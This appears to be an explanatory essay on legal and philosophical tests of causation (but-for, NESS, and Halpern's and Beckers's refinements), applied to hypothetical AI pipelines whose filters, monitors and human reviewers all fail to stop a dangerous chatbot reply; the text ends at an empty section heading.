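# Causal responsibility for AI harms when several safeguards fail

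## The causal question when several safeguards fail

Causal responsibility is the part of responsibility that depends on whether someone's conduct caused a harm. In negligence law, a careless person normally owes compensation only for harm that the carelessness caused. Courts apply this rule with little difficulty when one driver hits one pedestrian, but it is harder to apply when several people or machines had a part in preventing the harm and all of them failed. AI systems can produce harms of this kind because their operators put several checks on them.

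An AI pipeline consists of an AI system and the software filters, monitoring programs, people and organisations its outputs pass through. A safeguard, or layer, is any part of the pipeline, whether software or a person, that is meant to stop a harmful output or action. Suppose an online pharmacy's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller and every safeguard misses the reply. A customer takes the dose and ends up in hospital.

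The failure of several safeguards raises five questions, and answering one does not settle the others. Breach is conduct that falls short of a legal or agreed duty, whether or not it had any effect. Causation is whether a given breach made the harm happen. Scope of liability, which older cases call proximate cause, is the legal limit on which caused harms a wrongdoer answers for. Apportionment divides one loss among the people responsible for it. The fifth question is what to repair, which the pharmacy's engineers ask mainly to prevent the next dangerous reply.

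### The but-for test

The usual test of causation is whether a condition is a but-for cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. Under section 26 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that many courts follow, conduct is a factual cause "when the harm would not have occurred absent the conduct", as reproduced in Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact*.

Jurors apply the but-for test by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. The Ninth Circuit's *Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined* (2022), a model jury instruction for discrimination cases, describes this method and gives the example of two drivers who collide after one runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn. If either had driven properly, there would have been no crash, so each failure is a but-for cause.

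A breach can also turn out to have caused no harm, as in *Seth Doull & another v. Anna C. Foster & another*, a 2021 malpractice appeal in the highest court of Massachusetts, published on FindLaw. Laura Doull went to a medical practice three times in the spring of 2011, short of breath. The nurse practitioner, Anna Foster, attributed this to asthma and allergies, and the supervising doctor, Richard Miller, did not examine Doull. Doull had blood clots in her lungs, and she died of the resulting disease in 2015. The jury found that both human safeguards had failed through negligence, Foster in missing the diagnosis and Miller in supervising her. But it also found that neither failure caused the harm, so the family recovered nothing. A defence expert had testified that the clots were already chronic by that spring, so a correct diagnosis would have come too late.

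The test compares what happened with what would have happened had the defendant taken proper care, not with what a perfect safeguard would have done. A filter that its operator runs with every reasonable precaution will still miss some outputs, and such a miss is a failure without a breach. Even where there is a breach, the comparison can be hard to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of a defendant who destroys the life preserver on a tug, after which a crewman falls overboard and drowns. It is unclear whether anyone would have thought to throw the life preserver, or thrown it in time and far enough. With software, engineers can sometimes test what would have happened by running the harmful output through a corrected filter, but they cannot rerun a human reviewer's decision under the original conditions.

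### A filter, a monitor and a reviewer

The pharmacy has three safeguards. A filter, F, can block a dangerous reply by itself. A monitor, M, reads each reply before release and flags the dangerous ones to H, a pharmacist on duty, who can hold them back. M cannot block anything, and H sees only what M flags. That night, F was off because a contractor had switched it off for an update and forgotten to switch it back on. M's vendor had set the alarm threshold so high that M did not flag the reply. H had left the review queue and would not have seen a flag. We assume that each safeguard, if working properly, would have done its part with this reply.

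F is an independent backup that can stop the harm whatever the others do. M and H form a dependent chain, which stops the harm only if both work. The harm therefore occurs if F fails and either M or H also fails.

The but-for test changes one failure at a time and leaves the others in place. If F had been on, the reply would never have reached the customer, so F's failure is a but-for cause. If only M's threshold had been lower, M would have flagged the reply, but H would not have been at the desk to see the flag, and the customer would still have received the reply. If only H had been at the desk, no flag would have appeared in the queue, and the outcome would have been the same. Neither M's failure nor H's is therefore a but-for cause, because the chain from M to H would have worked only if both failures had been corrected.

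The vendor can thus argue that the harm would have happened anyway because the pharmacist was absent, and the pharmacist can argue the same because the monitor was silent. Under the but-for test, both are right. Had H been at the desk, the vendor's mistake would have been a but-for cause along with the contractor's. H's absence therefore gives the vendor a defence, even though it did not improve the protection.

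The test is also a poor guide to repairs. A team that fixed only but-for causes would switch F back on but leave in place a monitor that does not flag and an unstaffed desk. The next time F failed, the pharmacy would have no working safeguard.

### Three independent backups

Suppose the pharmacy redesigns the pipeline so that M can block replies by itself and H reads every reply, flagged or not. F, M and H are now three independent backups, and all three fail again. If any one of them had worked, the reply would have been blocked even though the other two failed. Each of the three failures is therefore a but-for cause of the harm.

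When redundant safeguards all fail, each failure still passes the but-for test. No single layer is necessary for safety while the others work, but the harm occurs only if every layer fails. If a door has two locks and a burglar cannot break either, he can get in only if both are open, so each open lock is necessary to the burglary. The but-for test has difficulty when the dangers are redundant, as when two gunmen each fire a fatal shot and neither shot is necessary to the death.

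The Massachusetts court addressed a version of the same mistake in *Doull*. The plaintiffs had argued that when a harm has several possible causes, none of them can be the but-for cause. The court attributed this argument to a "mistaken belief" that a harm can have only one but-for cause, and answered that a harm can have any number of factual causes.

So if the contractor who left F off says that another layer should have caught the reply, that is a weak defence. The contractor is imagining a case where F is still off but M or H works. To test whether F's failure was a cause, we have to imagine F on and M and H failing just as they did. The contractor has shown only that other people's failures were causes too. A real defence, like the one in *Doull*, would be evidence that the reply would have gone out even with F running, perhaps because nobody had written a rule about painkillers.

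Jurors may still find the remark persuasive. A separate opinion in *Doull* agreed with the result but objected to using the but-for test when a harm has several causes, partly because the test helps defendants who blame an "empty chair", meaning someone who is not on trial. It would have kept an older instruction that asks whether the conduct was a substantial contributing factor in the harm. The majority thought that phrase was vague enough to let jurors skip causation, and preferred to tell them plainly that a harm can have more than one cause. That reminder should be enough for independent backups, where the empty-chair argument is mistaken. It can't help with the dependent chain, where the argument is correct because M's failure is not a but-for cause while H is away from the desk.

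The contractor does better to argue about scope of liability than about causation. Tort law does not impose liability for all the harm that a wrong factually caused. Open Casebook explains that the Third Restatement dropped the term "proximate cause" because the real issue is whether the defendant should be held responsible. A superseding cause is a later event that cuts off an earlier wrongdoer's liability. Under the Second Restatement, a third person's failure to prevent the harm is generally not a superseding cause, with an exception when the duty to prevent it has passed to that person. A third person's negligence is also not a superseding cause if it was a foreseeable consequence of the defendant's own negligence. Open Casebook reports that the Third Restatement reaches much the same conclusions. Companies add backups because they expect any one layer to miss something now and then,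 so it is hard for the contractor to argue that the other misses were unforeseeable.

The argument is more plausible when the later person knew of the danger. *Proximate Cause Decoded* (2002) suggests that when someone with a duty to the victim sees an obvious danger and does nothing, it may make sense to hold that person alone liable, especially if the first wrongdoer was trying hard. This might apply to a pharmacist who read the dangerous reply and approved it out of indifference, but probably not to one who had wandered off. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the cases, a later human act breaks the causal chain when it is intentional, and sometimes when it is reckless, but not when it is merely negligent.

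*The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* reports the bolder idea that a learning system may behave so unpredictably that its own conduct counts as a superseding cause. Even if that argument helps a chatbot's developer, it does little for someone who runs a filter, because the filter is there in case the chatbot replies unexpectedly.

If the argument about scope fails, all three parties are liable, and the remaining question is how much each must pay. Under joint and several liability, as Open Casebook's *Causation* describes it, the victim can recover up to the whole loss from any one of them, provided the total recovered does not exceed the loss.

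### When no single failure makes the difference

In a third design, F, M and H are three monitors, and the pipeline blocks a reply only if at least two of them vote to block it. An operator might choose this rule to reduce false alarms. All three miss the dangerous reply, which need not be unlikely if they share a weakness. If any one monitor had caught it, there would have been only one vote to block, and the reply would still have gone through. No single miss is therefore a but-for cause, although the three together clearly let the reply through.

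| Safeguards restored | F alone, or M and H together | Three independent backups | Two of three votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| F only | No harm | No harm | Harm |
| M only | Harm | No harm | Harm |
| H only | Harm | No harm | Harm |
| M and H | No harm | No harm | No harm |

More generally, suppose a pipeline needs *k* votes to block and *w* monitors vote to block, so harm occurs when *w* is less than *k*. Correcting one miss raises *w* by one, so a miss is a but-for cause only when *w* equals *k* − 1. With independent backups, *k* is 1 and harm requires *w* to be 0, so every miss is a but-for cause. When two votes are needed and none are cast, correcting one miss would still leave the pipeline one vote short, so no miss is a but-for cause. If one monitor had voted to block, the other two misses would both have been but-for causes, so the extra failure again reduces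 the number of but-for causes.

Harms like this one are overdetermined, which means they would still have happened if any one of certain conditions had been absent, but not if all of them had been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several kinds of overdetermination.

- Duplicative causes each complete a set of conditions sufficient for the same harm, as when two people fire fatal shots at once. The failures of M and H in the original pipeline have this structure, because either one, added to F's failure, was enough.
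- A pre-empted condition would have been sufficient, but something else produced the harm first. If two faulty AI agents are both about to delete a database and one gets there a minute earlier, the slower agent's command is pre-empted, and the law does not treat it as a cause.
- In an asymmetrical case one condition is sufficient and a lesser one is neither sufficient nor necessary, such as a shallow stab wound beside a mortal one. Courts hold the person behind the larger cause liable and disagree about the smaller.
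- In a mixed case there are three or more conditions and any two are sufficient. The two-of-three vote is a mixed case.

Courts have generally refused to let every defendant escape liability in such cases merely because there was more negligence than was needed to cause the harm, at least when the negligence consisted of actions. They are less consistent, and often more lenient, about failures to prevent harm, which include most safeguard failures.

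Section 27 of the Third Restatement covers duplicative causes. If several acts operate at the same time, and each would have been a but-for cause in the absence of the others, each counts as a factual cause. *Doull* adopted the rule for what the court called "exceedingly rare" cases. If a failure can count as an act, the wording fits M and H in the original pipeline, since M's silence would have been a but-for cause if H had been present. It fits the vote badly, because without the other two misses, two monitors would have voted to block and the remaining miss would have done no harm. The Restatement's commentary allows for competing sets of causes, which may bring the vote within the rule. Section 27 determines only who is a cause, and Sebok points out in *Damages* that it leaves the division of the loss to a later rule.

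Each miss in the vote was neither necessary for the harm nor sufficient for it alone. The United States Supreme Court remarked in 2014, in a passage that *Doull* quotes, that such conduct cannot strictly be said to have caused the outcome, though the court accepted in the same judgment that the law sometimes needs a less demanding standard. The UK Supreme Court found causation in a similar situation in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and Others* (2021). Businesses had insured themselves against losses from disease within a set distance, such as 25 miles, and the government then closed them in response to COVID-19 cases across the country. No single local case was necessary or sufficient for the closures, but the court treated every case that had occurred by then as a separate and equally effective cause. The court was interpreting insurance policies, so its decision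 does not settle what a negligent monitor vendor owes, but it shows that judges have accepted a cause that fails the but-for test and could not have done the harm alone. Legal theorists have a general test for such cases, the NESS test, which counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm.

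## Merged fires and twenty-six polluters: the NESS test

American courts dealt with harms like the one in the two-of-three vote long before lawyers had a test that fitted them. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (Minnesota, 1920) and *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (Wisconsin, 1927), the railway's fire merged with another fire, and the combined fire burned the plaintiff's property. Both railways lost, although each could argue that the other fire would or might have done the same damage. Under the but-for test that argument is a good defence, and anyone responsible for the other fire could have used it too.

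The tort scholar Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, points out that the two plaintiffs had to prove different things. In *Kingston* the evidence seems to have shown that each fire was big enough to destroy the property on its own. In *Anderson* the plaintiff only had to show that the railway's fire was "a material or substantial factor" in the damage, so that fire may have been too small to cause the damage alone.

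*Warren v. Parkhurst*, a 1904 New York case, went further. Twenty-six mill owners each discharged sewage into a creek above the plaintiff's land, and the stench made the land useless. The court called each discharge "merely nominal" and accepted that it would have done no harm by itself. A mill owner could therefore also say that the creek would have stunk without his sewage. The court answered, "No one defendant caused that injury. All of the defendants did cause it." Two higher courts affirmed the decision.

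### The test and its history

Wright explains these cases with the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". In its 2001 wording, a condition contributed to a consequence exactly when it was "necessary for the sufficiency" of some group of earlier conditions that really existed and together sufficed to bring the consequence about. To apply the test, we look for a group of conditions that were all actually present and were together enough for the harm, but would not have been enough without the condition in question. It doesn't matter if some other group was also enough.

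Wright traces the idea to David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that nobody perceives a causal force passing from one thing to another. We judge that one event caused another because we believe the sequence is an instance of a general law. The "if" part of such a law lists conditions that are together sufficient for the result in the "then" part. To exclude irrelevant facts, the "if" part should contain only conditions that the set needs to be sufficient. John Stuart Mill added that the same result may have several sufficient sets, even on a single occasion.

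H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré brought this account into legal theory in *Causation in the Law* (1959). But they apparently assumed that a cause must be either necessary for the harm or sufficient without the competing causes, which would exclude every mill owner in *Warren*. Wright dropped that restriction in 1985 and gave the test its present form. He tightened the wording slightly in 2001 after Richard Fumerton and Ken Kress raised technical objections.

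Requiring each condition to be necessary within the set excludes irrelevant ones. A lit match, dry fuel, oxygen and a pink ribbon in the arsonist's hair are together enough for a fire, but the first three are enough without the ribbon, so the ribbon is not a cause.

In discussing *Warren*, Wright calls the number of discharges needed to ruin the land *N*. Suppose that all 26 discharges were the same size and that *N* was 15. If one owner had discharged nothing, the other 25 discharges would still have ruined the land, so no owner's sewage was a but-for cause. But any owner's discharge together with 14 of the others was enough to ruin the land, and those 14 alone were not. Each owner's discharge is therefore a NESS cause, since one such set is enough to satisfy the test. The 11 discharges outside the set made the stench worse, but they did not stop the 15 from having their effect.

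### The fire that arrives too late

Suppose instead that one fire burns the house down and the second arrives an hour later. The second fire was big enough to destroy the house, but the house had already burned down. The second fire is a pre-empted condition, and a good test would not count it as a cause.

Wright excludes the second fire by requiring actual sufficiency. The conditions sufficient for a fire to burn down a house include reaching it while it is still standing. The first fire met all the conditions, but the second did not reach the house in time. The second fire would have been sufficient if the first had never started, but it was not actually sufficient. The same reasoning excludes the slower of the two faulty AI agents, whose command could delete the database only if the database still existed when the command ran.

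So anyone applying the test needs to know how each process went and how far it got, not just everything that was wrong with the system that night.

### Two misses out of three

All three monitors in the vote missed the dangerous reply. The reply, the two-vote rule, and the misses of F and M were together enough to release the reply whatever H did, because H had only one vote. Without F's miss, the others in this set would not have been enough, since F and H might both have voted to block. F's miss is therefore a NESS cause. The same reasoning applies to M's miss, and to H's when it is paired with either of the others.

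More generally, if there are *n* monitors and the pipeline needs *k* votes to block, a reply gets through when at least *n* − *k* + 1 monitors miss it. This threshold corresponds to *N* in *Warren*. Whenever a reply gets through, any one miss and *n* − *k* others form a set just large enough to let it through, so every miss is a NESS cause. A miss is also a but-for cause only if exactly *n* − *k* + 1 monitors missed the reply.

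With independent backups, *k* is 1 and the number of misses needed is *n*, so the only sufficient set of misses contains all of them. The NESS test and the but-for test then give the same answer. Wright notes that the NESS test reduces to the but-for test whenever only one set was or would have been sufficient.

The original pipeline is harder because H depends on M. F's failure seems to form a sufficient set with either M's silence or H's absence. But courts have often held that a defective safeguard did not cause the harm if nobody would have used it, as when a rental car had bad brakes but the driver never tried to brake.

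### What the Third Restatement settled

The Third Restatement replaces the "substantial factor" test of the earlier Restatements with the but-for test in section 26 and a rule for duplicative causes in section 27.

Stapleton's *Factual Causation* describes the different ways American courts used the phrase "substantial factor". Some used it to require that an injury be more than trivial, and others as a synonym for the but-for test. Some used it to avoid the but-for test when there were several sufficient causes, and some to disguise special rules for plaintiffs who could not prove causation. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, accepted Stapleton's advice to abandon the phrase and to put factual cause and scope of liability in separate chapters.

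The Second Restatement had a rule for merged fires, but it covered only forces that were "actively operating" and each sufficient to cause the harm. Wright illustrates the gap with a chain made to hold 200 pounds. Bob lets a link rust until the chain can hold only 150, and Carol, who doesn't know about the rust, hangs 220 pounds on it. The rusty link breaks. A permitted load of 200 pounds would have broken the rusty chain, and Carol's 220 would have broken a sound one, so neither fault was necessary. Because rust is a passive condition, the rule covered neither Bob nor Carol. Many safeguard failures are also passive, such as a filter that someone forgot to switch on. The rule did not cover *Warren* either, since no single discharge was sufficient.

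Section 27 no longer requires active forces, though it still refers to "acts". Its wording fits the two-of-three vote badly, but one of the official illustrations, which Stapleton reports, has the same structure. Paul's car is parked at a mountain lookout. Able, Baker and Charlie each carelessly lean on it at the same time, and it goes over the edge. One person's push could not have moved the car over the kerb, but the push of any two could. The Restatement treats each person's negligence as a factual cause.

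A court that follows this illustration has good reason to treat each monitor's miss the same way. It could still refuse, because leaning on a car is an act and missing a dangerous reply is an omission. Stapleton would probably not accept that distinction here. She thinks the law would treat two parents who each failed to control a child with a gun the same way as two careless hunters.

The words "at the same time" in section 27 (reproduced in Open Casebook) exclude the late fire, which would have burned the house an hour later, but they don't exclude every pre-empted condition. Suppose two faulty agents each schedule the deletion of the same database for midnight, and the scheduler runs the first request and discards the second. Without the first request, the second would have deleted the database at the same moment. On a literal reading of section 27, both requests are causes. Under the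 NESS test, only the first is, because the second never ran. In a similar example from Wright, a bullet kills someone at the moment when poisoned tea would have done so.

### Fact or responsibility

Jane Stapleton doubted for some years that cases like these raise a question of fact. In the standard example, a desert traveller has two enemies. The first poisons the traveller's water keg. The second, not knowing this, empties it, and the traveller dies of thirst. Lawyers and philosophers have long disagreed about which enemy caused the death. According to Wright, Stapleton argued that everyone agrees on what happened, so the disagreement must be about who should be held responsible for the death.

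Wright replies that we can still ask, as a matter of fact, which of the two processes was completed. The traveller died of thirst and never drank the poison. The second enemy's act was therefore a necessary part of a set of conditions that was actually sufficient for the death, and the first enemy's was not. Whether the law should still punish the first enemy, or make him pay compensation, is a separate question. Wright objects that Stapleton's approach treats the two questions as one.

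Stapleton also proposed a simpler test. We remove factors one at a time, in any order, and if we reach a point where removing the defendant's conduct changes the outcome, that conduct was involved. This works well for the vote. If we correct H's miss, the reply still gets through. If we then correct F's as well, the pipeline blocks it, so F's miss was a cause. Jurors might find this test easier to follow than one based on sufficient sets.

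It gives the wrong answer for the late fire. If we remove the first fire, the second burns the house down. Removing the second as well saves the house, so the second fire counts as a cause of a loss it did not contribute to. Stapleton added a rule against removing anything that had pre-empted the defendant's conduct. Wright calls this circular, because we would have to know which condition pre-empted which before we could use the test. That is a fair criticism of the test as a definition of cause, but it may not matter to an investigator with reliable timestamps, since the logs will often show which command ran first.

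The two positions have since moved closer together. In the 2010 essay, Stapleton argues that there are normative reasons for the law to use a broad notion of cause, but that whether a breach contributed to a harm is a matter of objective fact. She also accepts NESS as a useful algorithm for identifying contribution. Her example is a club committee whose five members all vote to expel someone when three votes would have been enough. Each vote is a cause because it is a necessary part of a sufficient set of three votes.

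The same example shows why causation and liability are separate questions. Suppose three of the five members voted properly and two voted in breach of duty. Each improper vote is still a cause of the expulsion, but Stapleton points out that it did the expelled member no legal damage, because he would have been expelled even if nobody had done anything wrong. In the pharmacy, suppose the operators of F and M took every reasonable precaution but their monitors missed the reply, while H's operator was negligent. H's miss is a NESS cause, but the other two misses were enough to release the reply, so H's operator can argue that the customer would have been harmed even if every operator had taken proper care.

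Wright reaches a similar result from the case law. Courts generally excuse a defendant who proves that the injury would have happened anyway without any wrongdoing, but not one who proves only that someone else's wrong would have caused it. Wright treats this as a limit on damages, not as part of causation. Under the Second Restatement's provision on merged fires, by contrast, a jury could find a defendant's negligent fire to be a substantial factor whether the other fire was innocent or someone else's wrong, as long as the defendant was not at fault for that other fire.

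### What counts as sufficient

In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, the computer scientist Halpern (2008) finds the NESS test intuitive but objects that it doesn't define "sufficient". He uses an example from Wright in which Paula poisons Victoria's tea and Victoria drinks it, but Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for Victoria's death, and the drinking alone was not, so the test would count the poisoning as a cause even though it plainly was not one.

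Wright answers that the set lacks the condition that Victoria was alive when the poison took effect. Halpern objects that adding this condition does not make the set any more sufficient. If Victoria drinks the tea, she ends up dead, whether the poison kills her or she is already dead when it would take effect. It is also unclear where to stop adding conditions. We might also have to add that Victoria was not immune to the poison and that nobody gave her an antidote.

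In his objection, Halpern calls a set of conditions sufficient if it guarantees the outcome by any route. Wright calls a set sufficient only if every step of one particular causal process took place, and the process of death by poisoning was never completed. His definition answers the objection about the tea, but it depends on a list of the steps in each process, and Wright has no general method for making one.

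Halpern repairs the test by using a causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each one that gives its value in terms of the others. Within the model, a set of events is strongly sufficient if it guarantees the outcome and still does so when we add any other facts true on the occasion. One such fact is that Victoria did not die at the moment the poison would have killed her. Once we add it, the poisoning no longer guarantees her death in every situation the model allows. An event is a cause if it belongs to a strongly sufficient set of actual events that would not be strongly sufficient without it.

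This demand is easy to meet for the pharmacy's vote. The operator wrote the blocking rule, so the code already contains the equation for releasing a reply. It is harder to agree on a model of what people do, such as whether the customer would have taken the dose after a warning.

Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on which alternatives the model includes. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, discusses an example in which one factory discharges 15 units of effluent, another discharges 13, and 14 are enough to do the damage. The first factory's discharge is a but-for cause, since 13 units would have been harmless. The second's is neither necessary nor sufficient. For Halpern, whether it is a cause depends on what the first factory could have done. If the first factory could have released any amount, the second's 13 units count as a cause, because they would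 have made the difference had the first released, say, 4. They do not count if the first factory could only have released 15 units or none, because they would make no difference in either case.

Something similar could happen in a pipeline that adds up risk scores. Suppose the pharmacy blocks any reply with a total score of 100 or more. The dangerous reply should have scored 113, but F scored it 15 points too low and M 13 points too low, for a total of 85. Correcting F alone would have brought the total to 100 and blocked the reply, but correcting M alone would have brought it only to 98. On Halpern's approach, M's error is a cause if F's error could have been any size, but not if F could only have been exactly right or 15 points too low.

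Wright would count M's error either way. F's score was at least 1 point too low, and that fact was sufficient together with M's 13 points but not without them. Wright insists that "at least" is not a verbal trick here, because it truly describes something that happened. This seems the better answer for deciding what M's vendor did, since it would be odd if the vendor's part in the harm depended on whether someone else's filter had a dial or a switch. Halpern's point still matters to an investigator, because two experts who build different models of the same pipeline can reach opposite conclusions while agreeing about every event that night.

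### When doing nothing comes out as a cause

Beckers (2020) argues in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* that the equations in a causal model are close to what Wright calls causal laws, so they can express the NESS test exactly. Beckers rejects Halpern's version of the test because it can miss a but-for cause. If a trainee assassin loses his nerve and his supervisor shoots the victim instead, the supervisor's shot is a but-for cause of the death, but it fails Halpern's test.

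In Beckers's version, a condition directly causes an outcome if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that guarantees the outcome whatever values the other variables take. Causation in general is a chain of such direct links. Wright also allows chains, but they produce a strange result. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers 2023) illustrates it with two snipers. If the first sniper fires, the victim collapses and the second sniper's bullet misses. Suppose the first sniper does not fire and the second kills the victim. Because the first sniper does not fire, the victim is not hit by a first bullet, and because of that, the victim is still standing when the second sniper's bullet arrives. Each step passes the NESS test, so the first sniper's not firing counts as a cause of the death.

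The same thing happens with the two faulty agents. If the first agent behaves properly and does not delete the database, the database is still there for the second agent to delete. Under the plain NESS test, the first agent's good behaviour is therefore a cause of the deletion.

Beckers's solution, the counterfactual NESS test, adds a requirement about the path from cause to effect. The condition must be a NESS cause of the outcome along some path of events, and it must have an alternative that would not have caused the same outcome along that path or any part of it. The first agent's restraint fails this test. It leads to the loss through two variables, whether the first command deletes the database and whether the second does. The alternative, deleting the database, would have led to the same loss through the first variable alone, which is part of the same path. If the first agent does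 delete the database, its command passes the test, because restraint would have caused the loss only through the second agent's command, which is not on the first command's path. The misses in the two-of-three vote also pass, since a vote to block never helps a reply get through.

Counterfactual NESS still differs from the but-for test, because the alternative action can lead to the same harm, provided it does so by another route. Beckers uses counterfactual NESS as the causal condition in a definition of moral responsibility for AI systems. A second condition concerns what the system believed, above all whether it thought another action would have made the outcome less likely. A court deciding whether a monitor vendor must pay would not need the condition about belief, but it would need some way to avoid blaming an agent for leaving a database alone.

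### What to tell a jury

Wright concedes that nobody can expect jurors, judges, lawyers or even law professors to apply the NESS test with full technical rigour. But he thinks people use the idea behind it without noticing whenever they ask how an accident came about.

Wright proposes three steps for use in court. Jurors first ask whether the harm would have happened without the conduct. If it would have, they ask whether the conduct was sufficient independently of any competing condition. If it was not, they ask whether it was "a causally relevant part, no matter how minimal", of a story that was actually completed. Wright would give jurors only the first step when there is no sign of duplicate or competing causes.

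In *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, West recommends the test to Scottish courts but notes that American judges do not appear to use it, although it is prominent among American scholars. West wants a test clear enough that different judges would reach the same answer on the same facts. Wright's third step may not meet that standard, because jurors must supply much of the answer themselves when deciding what is "causally relevant". Wright makes a similar complaint about "substantial factor". In the vote, a judge could avoid the phrase by telling jurors that any two misses were enough to release the reply, and that a monitor's miss counts as a cause if it was one of two such misses.

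## A rental car with bad brakes: failures to prevent harm

Most safeguard failures are omissions, such as a filter not blocking, a monitor not flagging, or a reviewer not looking. The NESS test gives a clear answer about the misses in the two-of-three vote, but it does not settle the case of M and H in the original pipeline, where M did not flag the reply and H would not have seen a flag if M had raised one. Lawyers have argued about this kind of double failure for decades, usually using an example about a rental car.

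A firm carelessly rents out a car with bad brakes. The driver, who does not know about the brakes, isn't paying attention and never presses the brake pedal, and the car hits a pedestrian. If the firm had repaired the brakes, the driver would still not have used them, and if the driver had pressed the pedal, the car would still not have stopped. Neither failure is a but-for cause, although the pedestrian would have been safe if both the firm and the driver had taken care.

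Not doing something can be a cause, odd as that may seem. John Stuart Mill discussed a sentry who is away from his post when the enemy surprises the army. Mill held that the sentry's absence did not produce the attack but was one of its conditions, because a sentry at his post would have prevented the surprise. Wright applies this to the car, treating its motion as one process and braking as another that would have stopped it. The bad brakes and the unpressed pedal matter only because each can make the braking fail, so we have to ask which of them did.

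### What the Alabama court decided

*Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (Sayre, 1928) is an Alabama Supreme Court case about a rental car with defective brakes. Bertie Green rented the car and ran into a woman named Adams, who sued the rental firm. In the version found in most discussions, given by David Fischer (1992) in *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases*, the driver did not use the brakes, and the court held that the firm was not liable because its negligence had not caused the accident.

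In *Rethinking the Saunders braking case*, a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, Wright (2025) withdrew that description, which he had also used. A jury's verdict against Tesla prompted the message. Wright says the court actually held that there was too little evidence that the brakes were defective.

That is closer to the opinion but still not exact. Sayre wrote that the evidence about the brakes was in "irreconcilable conflict" and that the court could not say it favoured Adams. Some evidence suggested that the driver had sped across a crowded crossing without trying to brake. The firm had asked for two jury instructions that fitted this version of events, but the trial judge refused to give them. The supreme court thought the instructions were correct, so it reversed the judgment and sent the case back without clearing the firm. The opinion treats a defect in the brakes and the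 driver's failure to use them as rival explanations. This may imply that a defect does not count if the driver never used the brakes, but the court did not discuss what would follow if both explanations were true.

The rule that lawyers take from *Saunders* has better support in other cases. In *Rouleau v. Blotner* (New Hampshire, 1931), a driver turned in front of an oncoming car without signalling, and the other driver was not looking. The court held that the missing signal did not cause the crash. In *Weeks v. McNulty* (Tennessee, 1898), a hotel had no fire escape, but the guest who died in the fire had not looked for one. The court held that the missing fire escape did not cause the death.

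### Brakes that never came into play

Wright's first answer, in 1985, agreed with these courts. If nobody presses the pedal, the car will not brake, even if the brakes work. Bad brakes have an effect only if someone tries to use them, and nobody did. The driver's omission was therefore a cause, and it pre-empted the firm's omission.

David Fischer pointed out that the argument works equally well in reverse. Bad brakes keep the car from braking whether or not the driver presses the pedal, so the driver's failure to press it has no effect. By this reasoning, the firm's omission is the cause and pre-empts the driver's. Fischer thinks Wright went wrong by leaving the bad brakes out of the set of conditions that contains the driver's omission, which amounts to adding good brakes that the car never had.

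One can also argue that both omissions are causes. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré imagined two switches that must both be turned off to prevent a fire. A different person is responsible for each switch, and neither turns it off. They counted both omissions as causes. But they also held that an employer who fails to provide safety equipment does not cause an injury if the worker would not have used it. David Fischer found it hard to reconcile these answers, since in both examples two people had to act and neither did. He concluded that the NESS test can support any of the three verdicts.

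Wright conceded in 2001 that the 1985 passage was too brief and looked reversible. To fix this, he considered the order of steps within the process, which he called causal priority. Braking starts when someone presses the pedal, and the condition of the brakes matters only after that. Nobody pressed the pedal, so the defect had no effect, even though the brakes went bad before the driver got into the car. The two switches have no such order because each works independently, so both omissions are duplicative causes of the fire.

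Wright allowed one exception. If the driver's reason for not pressing the pedal had been that he knew the brakes were useless, the firm's failure to repair them would have been a but-for cause.

David Fischer had considered a simpler explanation, that people blame whichever omission came last, but rejected it because some courts had allowed juries to find that an earlier omission was a cause. In one of these cases, a bank withheld information from a business and argued that a poor economy would have caused the same loss anyway. Wright replied that causal priority is consistent with that decision, since neither the bank's disclosure nor the poor economy depended on the other.

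*Rouleau* is harder to fit. A driver can signal whether or not anyone is looking, so the process of warning seems to start with the signal. On that description, the failure to signal came first, but the court held that it was not a cause. To reach the court's conclusion, Wright has to treat looking for a signal as the first step in using it. The order of the steps therefore depends partly on how we describe the safeguard.

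### The first omission that defeats the braking

Wright has since changed his mind about the car. In *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability*, Wright (2022) explains that we should analyse a successful process by looking for the full set of conditions that made it work, but a failed process by looking for the point at which it "irretrievably failed".

In the 2025 message, Wright applies this to *Saunders*: "You cannot cause the failure of an already failed causal process." If the brakes were bad, braking was already impossible when the driver reached the crossing. The firm's omission was therefore a cause of the injury, and Wright now says the driver's failure to brake was not.

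This view has some appeal, because nothing the driver did with the pedal could have stopped the car. But it means a driver who pays no attention at a crowded crossing does not cause an injury by failing to brake. He might still be liable for driving too fast, which is a separate breach and could be a but-for cause. It is also a little strange to say the braking had already failed when nobody had yet tried to brake.

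The philosopher Enno Fischer, in *Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers*, uses an example about a ball and a window against both of Wright's answers. A fielder catches a ball flying towards a window, with a solid brick wall between the fielder and the window. Wright argued in 2011 that the fielder prevents the window from breaking, because the fielder interrupts the ball's flight first. Fischer finds this implausible, since the ball could never have got past the wall. The driver's inattention is like the fielder and the bad brakes are like the wall, so being the first interruption does not obviously make the driver the only cause. The wall was there before the fielder, but this does not support Wright's later answer, because we would not say that the wall protected the window if the fielder caught the ball before it reached the wall.

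### Counting both omissions, or neither

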